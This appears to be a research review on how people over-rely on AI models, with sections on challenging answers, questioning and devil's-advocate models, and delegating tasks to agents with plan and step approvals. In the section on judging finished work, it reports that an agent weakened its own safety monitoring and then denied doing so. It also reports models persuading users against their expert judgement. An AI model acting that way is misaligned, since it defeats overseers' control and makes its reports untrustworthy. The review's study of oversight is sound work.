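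All these links are correlations. Participants had 15 minutes for each task, so someone short of time might have copied more and missed more errors. Low motivation or little knowledge of the subject could have the same effect. For the article and the trip, Liu and colleagues also measured over-reliance by counting the planted errors in the finished work. Anyone who pasted in more of the model's text would tend to include more of those errors, so part of the link with copying comes from how they measured over-reliance.

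Copying can be harmless in other settings. In the factory experiment, 29 of the 64 chatbot users pasted at least part of a task description into the chatbot. They finished about 59 seconds faster on average, with no significant difference in accuracy. Because they were copying the question rather than the answer, software that warns people about copying would need to distinguish between the two.

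People may also settle early into a way of using a model. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed 139,535 chats by 7,955 users from April 2023 to May 2024. They looked at the first message of each chat and separated what people wanted from how they asked for it. Most of their analyses covered 2,032 regular users, who had at least 10 chats over at least 15 days.

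Users settled on their phrasing within a few chats and reused it for many tasks. Wording from their early chats was 5 to 50 times more likely to recur later. People who tried more varied phrasing at first kept using the service for longer. Users began to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

This resembles path dependence, in which small early choices become hard to reverse. If Daniel's first few requests all begin "write me a letter", he may never discover that he could ask which facts would weaken his case. But the early messages may simply reflect a habit people already had. Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim. They also studied only opening messages, so their results don't show whether habits of checking or accepting answers form in the same way.

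### Challenging the model's answer

Daniel might try to check the model's advice by asking "Are you sure?" or explaining why he thinks it is wrong. Randazzo and colleagues examined what happened when management consultants did this in their working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025). Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers while choosing a brand to invest in, as consultants did in the team's study of working styles. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number at 244, which matches the full sample of the working-styles study.

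Randazzo and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies. When consultants first questioned a recommendation, the model supported it with more statistics and analysis. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be open, but kept its conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to logic, its own credibility and its rapport with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

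The online-learning researcher Stephen Downes objects that the study used a 2023 model and that the business problem may not have a correct answer. The first point is a good reason not to assume that current models respond the same way. The second matters because a good adviser would also defend a sound recommendation and supply more evidence when asked. Persistence is a fault only if the model defends wrong answers about as readily as right ones, and researchers would have to compare the two cases to find out.

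Models can also give in too easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models switched to the user's answer 56 per cent of the time on average when the user gave a full argument for it, and 85 per cent of the time after a casual challenge that the paper calls a "sure rebuttal". The consultants' experience was different, perhaps because they often asked GPT-4 to justify its answer, whereas these tests gave the model a rival answer to adopt.

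*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested arguments for both right and wrong answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions fell by about half, from 56 to 27 per cent, over three turns of misleading argument. When the arguments favoured the correct answer, it corrected 85 per cent of its mistakes. In the medical tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 was much less likely to change its diagnosis when it used more reasoning, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

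The two tests give a rough idea of what Daniel could learn from a challenge. Suppose he and the model disagree and one of them is right, with each equally likely to be.

| | GPT-4o, multiple-choice questions | GPT-5, diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer | 51% | 6–7% |
| Corrects a wrong answer | 85% | 27% |
| Chance that the model is right if it stands firm | 77% | 56% |
| Chance that the user is right if the model gives in | 63% | about 80% |

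If GPT-5 keeps its answer, the chance that it is right rises only from 50 to 56 per cent, because it usually does so whether it is right or wrong. A change of answer is rarer and tells us more. GPT-4o changes its answer often, so a change tells us little, but keeping its answer tells us more. The two tests used different questions and arguments, and Daniel's arguments might be more or less persuasive, so the exact percentages would not apply to his case.

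Newer models do seem harder to talk out of their answers. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that after the first or second line of attack, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek Chat typically abandoned a statement they had endorsed. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which were flagship models in February 2026, resisted these attacks and were harder to persuade. A firmer model is less likely to give up a correct answer because of a bad argument, but if a model never changed its answer, Daniel would learn nothing from seeing it defend that answer.

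### Checks outside the conversation

A model's defence of its answer is weak evidence partly because it comes from the same source as the answer. If the model has learned an outdated rule about deposits, it will probably use that rule again when Daniel asks it to explain. The conversation also contains its earlier reply and his side of the story, and both can influence what it writes next. A longer defence may still give him no independent evidence.

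He could open a new chat and ask the model to compare the two positions without saying which is his. This removes the earlier conversation but not the outdated rule, and it may not make the model harder to sway. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, GPT-4.1 sided with the challenger less often when it judged the two answers side by side (27 per cent) than in conversation (36 per cent), but GPT-4o mini did so more often (46 per cent side by side and 38 per cent in conversation).

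A different model might catch some mistakes. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, although more careful people may also be more likely to look for a second source. Walsh reports that Randazzo's team recommends fact-checking outside the chat and using separate "judge agents" to criticise a model's output. But a second model, including a judge agent, can share the first model's errors if both learned them from similar text.

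Daniel would get stronger evidence from something that doesn't depend on a model, such as his lease, the official rules or dated photographs of the flat. Suppose he would find support for the model's answer in the official rules 95 per cent of the time if the answer were right and 10 per cent of the time if it were wrong, perhaps because he misread them. Finding support would then raise the chance that the answer is right from 50 to about 90 per cent. For other tasks, he could recalculate a figure in a spreadsheet or run some code.

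People don't seem to test a chatbot's answers often. In *When the source is a bot*, every participant asked a chatbot at least two questions about the topic, but most wanted more information and were not testing what they had been told. The same people often questioned sources or compared several results when they used Google. A chat usually gives one answer instead of the competing sources that a search page shows side by side.

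If Daniel asks a housing adviser for help, he should describe the dispute and show the lease before he shows the model's letter, so that the letter doesn't anchor the adviser.

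## Models that ask questions, coach or disagree

Daniel had to challenge the model himself if he wanted to test its advice. Designers can instead have the model ask for the person's reasoning, coach them through the task or argue against what they have written. The person then has to produce an answer or defend one. Like cognitive forcing, this may reduce over-reliance by making people think, but it takes more effort. The model's questions and objections can also mislead people.

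Suppose Mei has to write a short essay on what ended the Great Plague of London. She believes the Great Fire of September 1666 ended it by burning the infected houses. This is a common mistake. Deaths had already fallen sharply by early 1666, and the fire mostly missed the suburbs where the plague had been worst.

She could ask any of three models for help. The first writes the essay. The second asks when deaths began to fall and leaves her to look it up. The third objects that deaths fell months before the fire and asks her to defend her claim. The table shows who supplies each part of the essay.

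| | Model that answers | Model that asks | Model that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claim | Model | Mei | Mei |
| Idea of comparing the dates | Model | Model | Model |
| The dates | Model | Mei | Model |
| Conclusion | Model | Mei | Mei |
| Wording | Model | Mei | Mei |

Even the model that only asks questions gives Mei an idea, because she can tell from its question where to look. But each model can lead to a different kind of error. Mei may copy wrong dates from the first model, keep her own mistake if the second never asks about dates, or change something she had right if the third objects to it.

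### Questions, suggestions and rewriting

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several kinds of help with a creative task. They asked 486 people to think of new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers. One group worked alone and another chatted freely with GPT-4.1. The other three groups wrote down an initial idea and then used GPT-4.1 in one of these modes:

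- In the question mode, the model used facts about car parts and analogies from other fields to prompt alternative ideas. The user chose one, and the model asked questions to help develop it.
- In the suggestion mode, the model offered three alternative ideas and then three ways to develop the user's choice.
- In the model-led mode, the user wrote no more than ten words and the model turned them into a full idea, which the user could edit.

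Maier and colleagues call the first two modes human-led. Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. A program measured diversity by how far each idea's meaning was from the average meaning of the other ideas in its group. Participants rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 7 and their mental workload from 0 to 100.

| | Quality | Diversity | Ownership | Workload |
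|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Model-led | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| No model | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Only the question and model-led modes produced significantly better ideas than working alone. The question mode led to more varied ideas and a stronger sense of ownership than the model-led mode, but people found it much more demanding. People who worked alone felt the most ownership. The suggestion mode kept the user in charge but did not clearly improve the ideas, and it took almost as much effort as the question mode.

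The researchers also read 20 conversations from each mode. In the model-led mode, 90 per cent of people accepted the rewritten idea without developing it further. In the question mode, everyone added something substantial, and 40 per cent also added a new idea. The experts rated the model-led ideas highly, so accepting the rewrite was not necessarily over-reliance. The experiment measured the quality of the output and how people felt about it, but did not test whether people could reject a bad idea.

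In a second experiment, 640 people were asked to invent a product for university students. Questions and model-led rewriting again improved quality, and suggestions again did not. This time, however, suggestions led to much more varied ideas than a single model-led rewrite, and the question mode led to less varied ideas than ordinary chat. The finding about quality therefore looks more reliable than any general claim that questions keep ideas diverse. The question mode also supplied facts and analogies, so the questions alone may not explain all of its benefit.

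### Questions about what the user wants

Many assistants also ask questions to find out what the user wants before they answer. If a model asks Mei whether she prefers a formal or a lively style, she can answer without thinking about the plague. She may also feel that the model has understood the assignment.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 180 people, who each worked on three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation, and the other half received it straight away. Two of each person's three recommendations broke a requirement stated in the instructions. Participants could spot the error by comparing the recommendation with the instructions, but in a pilot study only six of 21 people noticed such an error.

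People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time reviewing the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more of them unchanged, including the wrong ones. Their general trust in the assistant was no different.

They were also more likely to accept an error about something the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. An assistant could ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend an installer who suited their preference but was not available in time. The question would have drawn the user's attention to the installation without prompting them to check the date.

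This is direct evidence about reliance, and it is evidence against the idea that questions generally make people more careful. However, the questions also led to recommendations that matched people's preferences. Zheng and colleagues didn't test these separately, so people may have been less careful because they had answered questions, because the recommendations suited them, or both.

### A model that argues back

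*How Reflection Enhances Task Factuality in the Use of Large Language Models* (Tarafdar, Adam and Nguyen, 2026, *Journal of Management Information Systems*) reports an experiment much closer to Mei's essay. The researchers had 280 people write a short essay with a language model, randomly assigning them to a conversational or an adversarial mode. In an interview with the Isenberg School of Management, Tarafdar says conversational answers fit what the user already believes, while adversarial answers challenge it. Adam, in the University of Göttingen's *AI as a Sparring Partner*, says the model should offer counter-arguments, point out weaknesses and suggest other perspectives.

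The researchers scored the essays for factuality, which they define as how well the text corresponds to reality and verifiable facts. They assessed this objectively instead of asking the writers to rate their essays' accuracy. Tarafdar and Adam both say the essays were most factual when the model challenged the writer and the writer was willing to rethink their assumptions.

The paper calls these ways of thinking shallow, dialogic and critical, whereas Tarafdar's interview lists them as shallow, adaptive and dialogic. In the interview, a shallow thinker relies on what they already know, an adaptive thinker makes small adjustments, and a dialogic thinker questions their basic assumptions. "Dialogic" in the interview therefore probably corresponds to "critical" in the paper.

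Suppose the model tells Mei that plague deaths fell before the fire. If she reflected only shallowly, she would keep her claim that the fire ended the plague. If she adjusted it slightly, she might write that the fire "helped" to end the plague. If she questioned the assumption itself, she would drop the fire as the cause and look for a better explanation.

The paper treats these states as mediators, so the model's manner affects how people think, which affects how factual their essays are. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two modes fair, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to think critically. Those who did think critically may have known more about the topic or been more motivated, and might have written more factual essays anyway. The model in the comparison mode also tended to agree with people, so part of the difference could come from harm done by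 that agreement.

Factuality measures output quality, not reliance. An essay could become more accurate because the writer rejected a false statement from the model or accepted a true objection. Tarafdar and colleagues recommend training people to reflect while they use a model, but the essay score cannot show whether reflection makes them better at spotting the model's mistakes.

### Feeling successful and being successful

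A model can coach someone through a task without disagreeing with them. In *Coaching or Crutching?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI help for 200 job seekers working on an interview-style analytical coding task. "Crutch AI" provided information when asked, while "Coach AI" offered guidance and feedback without being asked.

People with the coach were more confident that they had done well. Their code was easier to read, but external evaluators found no significant difference in how well it worked. The researchers suggest that coaching may create a "productivity illusion", in which people feel more successful than their results justify.

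That explanation goes a little too far. Readable code is a real improvement, because other programmers have to understand code before they can maintain it. The lack of a significant difference in function also doesn't prove that the two groups' code worked equally well. Still, the extra confidence would be a poor guide to whether a candidate's program worked. The experiment measured confidence and output but not reliance, so it doesn't show whether people with the coach were more likely to follow bad advice.

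### Devil's advocates in group decisions

A devil's advocate argues against a view to test it, whether or not they disagree with it. People who take this role in a meeting may argue half-heartedly or worry about annoying their colleagues. A model has no standing in the group to lose, so it is an obvious candidate for the role.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried this with 350 people in 120 small groups. The participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw one from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case in a group chat and made a final choice. The majority's choice became the group's decision. RiskComp was a simple statistical model. The researchers deliberately trained it on biased data, so it predicted poorly for Black defendants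 with few previous offences.

Some groups also had a devil's advocate running on GPT-3.5. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the view most of the group started with. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

Only the version that argued against RiskComp throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was small (0.135 standard deviations) and only just significant (p = 0.047). It came mainly from cases similar to RiskComp's training data, not from the cases where RiskComp's bias mattered most.

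Chiang and colleagues describe the gain as more appropriate reliance. But this devil's advocate did not significantly change how often groups followed RiskComp, either when it was right or when it was wrong. None of the four versions significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions. The researchers compared four versions on several measures, so the single significant gain could easily be due to chance.

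The groups with the highest accuracy rated their own performance the lowest of any condition, at an average of 4.11 out of 5. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate. The job seekers, by contrast, felt more confident, but their code did not clearly work better. How people feel about a session is therefore a poor way to judge either kind of help.

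*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, by Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger improvement with a more recent model. In the experiment, 138 groups of three people had to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. GPT-5 followed the chat in two thirds of the groups. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute or argue for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It wasn't given the candidates' ratings or told which one was best.

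Groups agreed on the right candidate in 15 of 46 cases (33 per cent) without GPT-5 and in 26 of 46 (57 per cent) with it. The figure with GPT-5 was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. People reported no difference in workload.

The experiment cannot show how much the devil's advocate contributed, because the same system also wrote summaries and encouraged quiet members. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were far more likely to reach unanimous decisions of any kind. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last member of a group that already favored the right candidate. The study measured the accuracy of decisions, not reliance, since GPT-5 had no evidence-based recommendation for people to follow.

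Disagreement from a model may also make it easier for people to disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "senior" members and one "junior". The model's counterarguments made the atmosphere of the discussion more flexible and people more satisfied. In another version, juniors could privately send the model their objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. These juniors took part more but felt less safe. The results don't show whether anyone relied on the model appropriately.

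### What it costs to withhold the answer

Thinking through a question or an objection takes time. In the experiment on reoffending, groups wrote about 198 more words when the devil's advocate argued against RiskComp throughout than when they had no devil's advocate. The extra time may be worthwhile for a hiring decision but not for choosing a restaurant. A junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which tested a similar system, said it would be better to do without the AI if the outcome was the same either way.

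Some people also find the questions annoying. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared ways of wording AI advice about information, and participants especially disliked styles that asked questions, including Socratic questioning. In Chiang's experiment, GPT-3.5 sometimes repeated an argument or asked about facts that nobody had, and some groups mocked it or decided to ignore it. Better models may avoid those mistakes, but some people will still want a plain answer. People in Maier's question mode, though, reported slightly more enjoyment on average than those in the other modes, even though they found the work demanding.

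Users who dislike a model's questions can often switch to a model that simply answers. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) showed people a message with three possible replies. They most often preferred the direct answer, although questions designed to provoke curiosity made them more interested in the topic. These were choices between sample replies, so they don't show how many people would switch models. Participants in Maier's experiments could not switch modes. If the people who most need to think are also the first to switch, a questioning model will help less in practice than in an experiment.

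A model does the most serious harm when it talks someone out of a right answer. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counts these cases separately from corrected mistakes, and Schemmer and colleagues also use a separate rate for each. Studies of models that disagree with people should do the same.

Suppose Mei correctly writes that the Great Fire began by accident in a bakery. A model told to disagree could point out that a Frenchman named Robert Hubert confessed to starting it and was hanged. Mei could confirm both facts and still be misled if the model left out that Hubert reached London two days after the fire began.

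How much this matters depends on how often she is right. Suppose 80 of 100 claims in her essays are correct and the model objects to all 100. If she gives up 60 per cent of her wrong claims and 10 per cent of her right ones, she corrects 12 mistakes and introduces eight. If she instead gives up 20 per cent of her right claims, she introduces 16 and ends up with more mistakes than she started with. When 80 per cent of her claims are correct, constant disagreement reduces her mistakes only if she is more than four times as likely to give up a wrong claim as a right one.

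*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that gave recommendations with one that analysed the decision and one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The AI that analysed the decision reduced both when it performed badly, so a model may be able to make people think without always taking the opposite side.

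Mei could ask the model to object only when it has specific evidence, and to say so when it finds no problem. An objection would then give her some reason to doubt her claim, whereas a model that always disagrees would have objected even if she was right.

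## Handing over whole tasks

Someone who delegates gives the model the whole task and judges the result, having seen few or none of the steps. Mei, by contrast, writes her own essay and uses the model to question it. Suppose Rosa runs a small charity and has to arrange a two-day meeting in Leeds for 30 volunteers. She could ask a chatbot to suggest hotels and then make the booking herself. Or Rosa could delegate the job to an agent that can use a browser and email, returning after it has booked the rooms and written to everyone.

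Rosa can read advice before deciding whether to follow it, but when she delegates a task, she makes her main decision before the agent has produced anything. She can base that decision only on how well she expects the agent to do. After delegating, she may have up to three more chances to catch a mistake.

| Decision | What Rosa can see | An error that could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Her request and her past experience with the agent | The agent writes good emails but is poor at comparing cancellation terms |
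| Approving the plan | A list of intended steps | No step covers wheelchair access |
| Approving single steps | One action, such as a payment | The payment is for too few rooms, and Rosa clicks "approve" out of habit |
| Reviewing the result | A booking and a summary | The agent overlooked a cheaper hotel |

These decisions aren't independent checks. If Rosa types the wrong weekend into her request, the plan, the payment and the booking will all match the request, so each will look correct.

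### How much people hand over

In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic measures how much of the decision-making people leave to Claude. The measure is a scale from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy), unlike the five conversation patterns. Calculations and translations score low because the request largely determines the answer. Websites, games and presentations score high because Claude has to choose among many possibilities.

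Anthropic compared its coding agent, Claude Code, with its chat service and Cowork, a product that can also take on long tasks. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and its autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher there across all conversations. About two thirds of this difference came from people handing over the same tasks more completely, and the rest from people making different things. The contrast was sharpest for blog posts and articles, which took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation but a single user prompt in the median Claude Code session.

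Claude Code sessions also used Anthropic's most capable models far more often, which might have made people more willing to hand over work. But the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that used the same model, Sonnet, so the product, or the kind of person who chooses it, seems to matter.

These figures measure delegation, not whether it was justified. The autonomy scale doesn't show how good a blog post was or how good the user's own version would have been. A user might put detailed notes and an outline into a single prompt, or spend 13 rounds repairing a poor draft. Even if the agent arranges the meeting slightly less well than Rosa would, she may be right to hand it over if doing so saves her a day.

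Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people keep, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of decisions about how to do the work. Candelon and colleagues saw a similar division among the consultants they called cyborgs.

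Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average. It took about eight when users made most of the decisions about how to do the work, and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning. People who leave the planning to an agent therefore have fewer chances to correct it.

### Choosing what to hand over

Rosa's expectations of the agent probably come from other tasks. If it has written good emails for her, she may expect it to choose a good hotel. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how far such expectations carry over. They gave 240 people three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions, and people chose whether to answer each one themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the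 AI would get the next one right. The researchers simulated the AI and scripted it to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

People's ratings of the AI partly carried over from one task to the next. If they rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict for everyday use, where one model does all the tasks and careless mistakes in one give some reason to expect them in another. In this experiment, though, performance on one task was a misleading guide to performance on another, since an AI that was nearly always right about pictures was usually wrong about grammar.

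Some of the link may reflect people's general trust in automation rather than carry-over. People with more of this trust expected more of the AI in every task. Each extra point on a five-point measure of it went with an initial estimate about 8 points higher. The main analysis adjusted for stable differences between people, but it had only two observations per person and may not have fully removed them.

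People's expectations of the AI and confidence in themselves also predicted delegation. When the researchers considered both factors together, a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy went with about 21 per cent higher odds of letting it answer, while 10 points more self-confidence went with about 14 per cent lower odds. Rosa might therefore hand over the hotel search because the agent writes good emails, or keep a task the agent does well because it once got a date wrong.

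Participants seemed slow to learn from feedback. On average, they revised their expectations of the AI about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, implied. For example, suppose someone expects the AI to be right 50 per cent of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen five right answers and five wrong ones. One more right answer makes six out of 11, so the rule raises the expectation by about 4.5 points.

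That average combines two kinds of response. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed the same data and found that people's estimates did not change 67.3 per cent of the time. The estimates that did change moved about 95 per cent as far as the formula implied. Leaving out the unchanged estimates necessarily raises this figure, so the figure doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly when they pay attention. An unchanged estimate also doesn't prove that someone learned nothing, because they may have rounded to a convenient number or grown tired of answering.

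Participants learned the right answer after every question, but Rosa may never find out that another hotel was cheaper, so she has less evidence than they did to correct her expectations.

### Delegation and advice in a quiz

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied delegation and ordinary advice among the same people. In 24 quiz matches, 23 expert players teamed up with AI agents running on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The players made 387 decisions about delegation and 1,440 about whether to adopt an AI's answer.

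On some questions, the first player to buzz gave the answer, and an AI could buzz without asking its teammates. Teams therefore delegated by default, and had to mute an AI for the rest of the game to stop it from answering. A wrong answer could cost points and shut the whole team out of the question. One question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI buzzed and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

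In an earlier version of the paper, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams gained points by muting the AI. But they judged that only 9 per cent of muting decisions came at the best moment and that 73 per cent came too late. The late muting suggests over-reliance, though some delay is unavoidable, because the researchers identified the best moment with hindsight, while a team has to hear some wrong answers before it has good reason to mute an AI. The remaining 18 per cent of decisions came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20, and those teams gave up correct answers the AI might have supplied.

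On the other questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Teams missed correct suggestions in 3.7 per cent of opportunities, and the AIs misled them in 1.5 per cent. Both figures are low compared with those from most experiments with laypeople. The players knew this kind of question well, had their own answer to compare with the AIs' answers, and could discuss it with teammates.

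Under-reliance rose to 60.7 per cent when an AI agreed with the team's wrong first answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. But if one AI agreed with the team and the other disagreed, the agreement was itself evidence for the team's answer, which then had more support than its rival. The confidence scores were little better than chance as a guide to which answer was right when people and AI disagreed. Keeping the answer may often have been reasonable, even though it was wrong in these cases.

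The teams did better than either the players or the AIs alone, a result known as complementarity. The question writers had made this easier by aiming for questions on which people and AIs would have different weaknesses.

Muting an AI affected the rest of a game, whereas adopting its answer affected one question, so the error rates aren't comparable and don't show that people are worse at delegating than at judging advice. It is clearer that people could see less when delegating. A team could reject a foolish answer after seeing it on the screen, but to stop an AI from buzzing with one, the team had to predict that it would.

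### Approving a plan

An agent can narrow this gap by showing the user what it intends to do. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used a GPT-3.5 agent to complete six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan and then carried out one action for each main step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and change each action, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

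| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Plan only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

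In the groups that couldn't edit the flawed plans, between 79 and 97 per cent of people, depending on the task, said they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The plans probably looked sound because they had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of what the task required. Trust in the credit card plan was partly justified, because the agent still got the right result 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened. But the currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one.

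Editing gave people a chance to repair the currency plan, though few succeeded. It also made good plans worse. The alarm plan started with a quality score of 5 out of 5, but after editing it averaged 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and significantly fewer people ended up with the right alarms. People may look for something to change when they are invited to edit.

A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. For the trip to Japan, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. More than three quarters of the people who could check its actions still ended up with a wrong result, though they got a correct one about five times as often as people who couldn't check. Across all the tasks, the final plan had the top quality score in 717 cases, and the agent still produced a wrong result in 235 of them.

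He and colleagues conclude that involving people in the actions helps more consistently than involving them in the plan. The evidence is thin, because the gain was significant only for the trip to Japan. For the alarms and flights, people who could check only the actions did slightly worse than people who couldn't intervene at all. Being involved also took more effort and lowered people's confidence, but it didn't make them better at telling right results from wrong ones.

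Current agents are far more capable than one that runs on GPT-3.5, so the success rates are out of date. The trade-off may also have shifted, because a better agent writes good plans more often, so users have fewer flaws to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. People's readiness to trust a tidy plan seems less likely to have changed.

### Approving single steps

An agent can also ask for permission before each action. This would let Rosa block a payment for too few rooms, but if the agent asks dozens of times, she may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

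Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn runs from the user's prompt until Claude stops), compared with 5 per cent for people with about 10 sessions.

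Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show that they catch more mistakes. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. People who have turned off approvals also have to interrupt to stop an action, because the agent no longer asks them first. The figures compare different people, so they may partly reflect who kept using the product.

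Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users can correct it when it stops, but Zheng and colleagues found that answering an assistant's questions about preferences can make people less careful with its output.

Anthropic also examined actions that agents took through its programming interface. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67 per cent on highly complex ones. One likely reason for the difference is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

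More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because if one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9 per cent of requests. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people look harder at larger decisions, but it doesn't show that they reject the right plans. A user may turn down a sound plan, much as some of He's participants made a sound plan worse, or may change their mind about what they want.

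Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check.

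That check became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. It allows actions it classes as safe and blocks those it classes as risky. Users see fewer requests, but they now rely on the check as well as the agent. A check of this kind could stop an agent from deleting Rosa's files, but probably not from booking a hotel five miles from the station.

An agent could instead ask for approval only before actions that the user can't undo. In Anthropic's February study, about 0.8 per cent of actions through the programming interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would ask about eight times. Rosa would have a better chance of reading each request properly, and she would see the email to the volunteers before it went out. She would still have to catch reversible mistakes herself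 afterwards, such as a wrong total in the budget.

### Judging the finished work

When the agent has finished, Rosa can check the dates, the price and the number of rooms. She will find it harder to check what it did along the way, such as which hotels it ruled out or whom it sent the volunteers' addresses to. The agent's own account is not enough, because it may be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that an agent had weakened a safety monitoring system during a task and then denied doing so.

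Knowledge of the subject seems to help people direct an agent and judge its work. In its study of 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task rather than their programming skill. An accountant who had never written code could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a program had to apply to the accounts. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

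| | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Gave up without any code, in sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

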